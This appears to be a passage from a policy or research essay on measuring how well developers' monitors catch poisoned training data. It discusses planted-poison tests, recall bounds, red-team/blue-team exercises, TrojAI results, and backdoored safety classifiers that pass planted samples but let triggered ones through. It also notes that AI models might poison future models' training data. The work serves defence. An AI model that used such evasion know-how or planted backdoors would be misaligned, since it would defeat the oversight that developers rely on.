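The test tells the developer little if the planted poison doesn't work, because a detector may be responding to some oddity that working poison lacks. The developer can check that the poison works by training three small models: one on the clean copy of the data, one on the copy with all the poison, and one on what remains of the poisoned copy after monitoring. If only the second model misbehaves, the poison works and the monitoring removed enough of it to prevent the misbehavior.

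Fifty planted documents would probably be too few to produce a backdoor, since even 100 were not enough in the 250-document study. The developer could make several hundred in the same way, train on all of them to check that they produce a backdoor, and plant a random 50 to measure recall. Planting only 50 doesn't work for detectors that look for groups of similar samples, because they need as many samples as an attacker would use.

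The smallest model in that study had 600 million parameters. Training a model that size on 12 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, or roughly 30 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. But poison that has no effect at this size may still work in a larger model. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining worked far less often in their smallest model than in their largest. The small model's training data also needs to include some clean data of the same kind as the poison, because Clarke and colleagues found poison that did almost nothing without it.

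Pretraining poison is the hardest kind to test because it also has to survive all later training. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say they are uncertain how to run such a test.

### Keeping the poison out of the real model

Banerjee and Aarne recommend attacking isolated replicas of the pipeline, because an attack on a real training run could corrupt the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing. They are not confident that a replica is realistic enough, but they accept less realism in exchange for safety.

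Planted samples can still leak through a forgotten backup or a shared cache. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), another study of agent memory, recorded an identifier for each of its 360 poisoned memories so the researchers could restore the clean collection exactly. A developer can keep hashes of the planted samples and search the production data for matches. Hashes won't find a sample that the pipeline has rewritten, so the poison should teach something harmless, such as a fixed nonsense phrase. The developer can also try each trigger on the next production model.

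Banerjee and Aarne also propose "canary testing", in which a developer regularly feeds the live filters malicious samples they should catch. If one gets through, someone may have tampered with the filters. The test checks that the filters still work as before, but it doesn't measure how they handle other kinds of poison.

### What 50 planted samples can show

If the monitoring misses each planted sample independently with probability *m*, it catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate when nothing was missed:

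*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 50 samples, the limit is 5.8%. The table includes limits for tests with a few misses, calculated by applying the same reasoning to the binomial distribution.

| Planted | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2 | 12.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

At a miss rate of 5.8%, an attacker who planted about 4,300 documents would get 250 through on average. Even a miss rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker facing a filter with that miss rate would need to poison only about 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

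These limits assume that each sample is a separate trial. Suppose the 50 samples contain ten of each of five kinds of poison, and the monitoring catches them all. For any one kind, ten successes out of ten mean the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. If the monitoring always catches either all or none of a kind, the test amounts to only five trials, and the monitoring could miss up to 45% of the kinds from which the five were drawn. Adding more kinds is therefore often more useful than adding more samples of the same kind. Li and colleagues used 19 attack set-ups to test their filter for captioned images.

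### Combining two stages

Suppose a perplexity filter has a recall of 80% and an LLM monitor has a recall of 70%. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the poison gets past both, and together they catch 94%. If the LLM monitor catches nothing that the filter missed, they catch only 80%. The table shows both cases for 100 planted samples.

| | Independent misses | LLM monitor adds nothing |
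|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 56 | 70 |
| Only the filter catches it | 24 | 10 |
| Only the LLM monitor catches it | 14 | 0 |
| Neither catches it | 6 | 20 |

An attacker who needs 250 surviving documents would have to plant about 4,200 in the first case but only 1,250 in the second.

The developer can't use the two recall figures alone to tell these cases apart. In the test copy, the filter should mark samples without deleting them, so that the LLM monitor reads all of them and the developer can compare which planted samples each one catches. With 50 planted samples, the filter would miss about ten. If the LLM monitor caught seven of those ten, its recall on samples the filter misses could be between 35% and 93%, and the combined recall between 87% and 99%.

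Stages that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same samples. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, where research teams competed to detect backdoored models, Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team. The improvement did not always carry over to models held back from the competition.

### Davidson's loop of attack and defence

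A developer's own staff might plant only poison that they expect to catch. Tom Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought proposes experiments in which an attacking team tries to train a model that escapes detection and then misbehaves in use.

1. Researchers give the defending team a complete record of the training data. The team can filter the data before training and use the record when it audits the finished model.
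2. The defending team sets up the best filters and audits it has, and the researchers freeze them.
3. The attacking team tries to get the most harmful behaviour it can past the frozen defences.
4. If it fails, it gets more freedom. It may insert large amounts of data at any point in training, test its attacks repeatedly against the frozen defences, or examine the weights of the half-trained model.
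5. Once an attack succeeds, the researchers freeze the attack, and the defending team looks for an answer.
6. If the defending team can't find a reliable one, it gets further security measures, such as keeping its filtering methods secret. When it wins again, the attacking team resumes.

Davidson suggests starting with a password that removes a model's safety restrictions, because he considers it the easiest attack. Banerjee and Aarne would run the exercise in the opposite direction, first giving attackers full access and knowledge of the defences, then removing these in later rounds. Either order can show how much access an attacker needs to succeed.

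Keeping one team's methods fixed shows which change affected the result, but it also favours the team that can still adapt. An attacking team with unlimited attempts against fixed filters will do better than an outsider who has to publish text and wait. A defending team that studies one fixed attack may find a defence that works only against that attack. Davidson therefore aims for a set of defences that also work against new attacks.

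Anthropic has automated a similar contest for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three versions of a biological-weapons filter. The attacker took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks to months. Poisoning experiments are slower because every attempt needs a training run.

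Without a complete record of the training data, the defending team is in a much weaker position, because it has only the finished model to examine for a secret password. Davidson suggests that the defenders may need to act after the attack is complete, with more computing power than the attackers and permission to fine-tune the model. They could, for example, train ten passwords of their own into the model, train all ten out again, and hope that this also removes the unknown one. The attackers can't adapt to a method that the defenders choose afterwards. In a real company, the defenders have this advantage only if nobody can alter the model after they finish.

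Davidson would put about 55% of further research into the case without data records, 40% into the case with them, and 5% into companies that can't prevent someone from swapping the finished model. He favors the case without records because he thinks companies are most likely to be in that position if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Planted poison can measure recall only on attacks the testers already know. A real attacker may invent a new one, and high scores could then give false confidence.

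TrojAI's results support this objection. Its 2024 round on language models accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams separated these models from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Researchers then ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as random guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times might be satisfied with an unreliable one. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05, so detectors don't always depend on the strength of the backdoor.

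A test with known attacks can still reveal serious weaknesses. Monitoring that misses published attacks is inadequate, whether or not it would catch new ones. Monitoring would probably fail some of these tests today, since Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique in June 2026 that could detect the number lists used in subliminal learning or the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied. By measuring such failures, a developer can learn where to rely on records of the data's origin instead.

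Developers can also estimate how much recall drops on unfamiliar poison. With five kinds of poison, they could tune the monitoring on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once. If recall falls from 90% to 40%, the lower figure is a better guide to new attacks. It may still be too high, because all five kinds come from published research and a determined attacker would look for something different. I would trust the results more as a list of known gaps than as an estimate of the chance of catching a real attack.

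### Shared tests and research programmes

TrojAI was the largest programme of this kind. It started work in 2020 with image classifiers and later added language models, game-playing agents and security software. Teams submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues call this blind testing crucial, because detectors easily overfitted to the models that teams had trained them on. Many worked well on a new model architecture but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

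The programme has ended, and its final report appeared in January 2026. Its test models remain available to researchers. It left models with more than 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and agents to future work. It concentrated on finished models and largely excluded finding poisoned samples in datasets, so its scores don't measure how well anyone monitors training data. A developer can still copy its blind test design.

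*BackdoorLLM* (2024) is a public benchmark that provides a standard set of programs for creating backdoored language models and testing defences on them. Its attacks include poisoning data, altering weights and manipulating reasoning. Reese and colleagues, who cite a 2025 version, describe it as one of the first benchmarks designed for studying backdoor attacks on language models.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily poisoned preference data changed 22 models in eight scenarios. Larger models were not always more resistant, and some backdoors also responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. The effect was log-linear in the fraction of data poisoned. These results can help a developer choose poison that works, but they don't measure a monitor's recall, and the models are now at least two years old.

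*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper by Kwon and colleagues, sets out a newer research agenda that covers poisoning of the monitors themselves. According to Forethought's summary, one of its five directions, infrastructure integrity, concerns whether backdoors survive the training that developers use to build safety classifiers. The accompanying post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor such a classifier. The classifier lost so little robustness that ordinary attack testing could miss the backdoor.

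A planted-poison test could also miss a backdoor in the monitor itself. The backdoored monitor would catch every planted sample that lacked its trigger but let through the attacker's samples that contained it. The post suggests that defenders may need monitoring from an independent source. A developer could run two monitors built by different companies on the same data and investigate the samples on which they disagree.

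### What developers disclose

Anthropic's roadmap and the archive of its earlier goals describe one check on the content of training data, but neither gives a detection rate for poisoned data. In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic planned to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for flagrant conflicts with Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reported that the review had found nothing beyond what existing checks caught, and that it no longer ran the review routinely. A recent repeat flagged nothing.

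That result is hard to interpret without a recall figure. The LLM monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment had an estimated recall of 41%. If 50 of a million examples were poisoned and a reviewer with that recall read 1% of the data, it would have only a 19% chance of flagging at least one poisoned example. Anthropic designed its review to check the data against the constitution rather than to find hidden poison, but planted samples would have shown what it could detect.

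Anthropic has come closer to a planted test in its audits of finished models. It tested its arguments for its models' safety on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Its risk reports also consider whether a model might poison the training data of future models. In February 2026, Anthropic said it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

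By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. One stated purpose is to ensure that nobody has manipulated its training. The company withholds some details of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so it may have unpublished measurements.

Developers already publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under Californian law and the EU's code of practice. They could report planted-poison results in the same documents, but publishing recall for each kind of poison would also show attackers which kind to use. For government-led exercises, Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results and sharing only anonymised lessons among companies.
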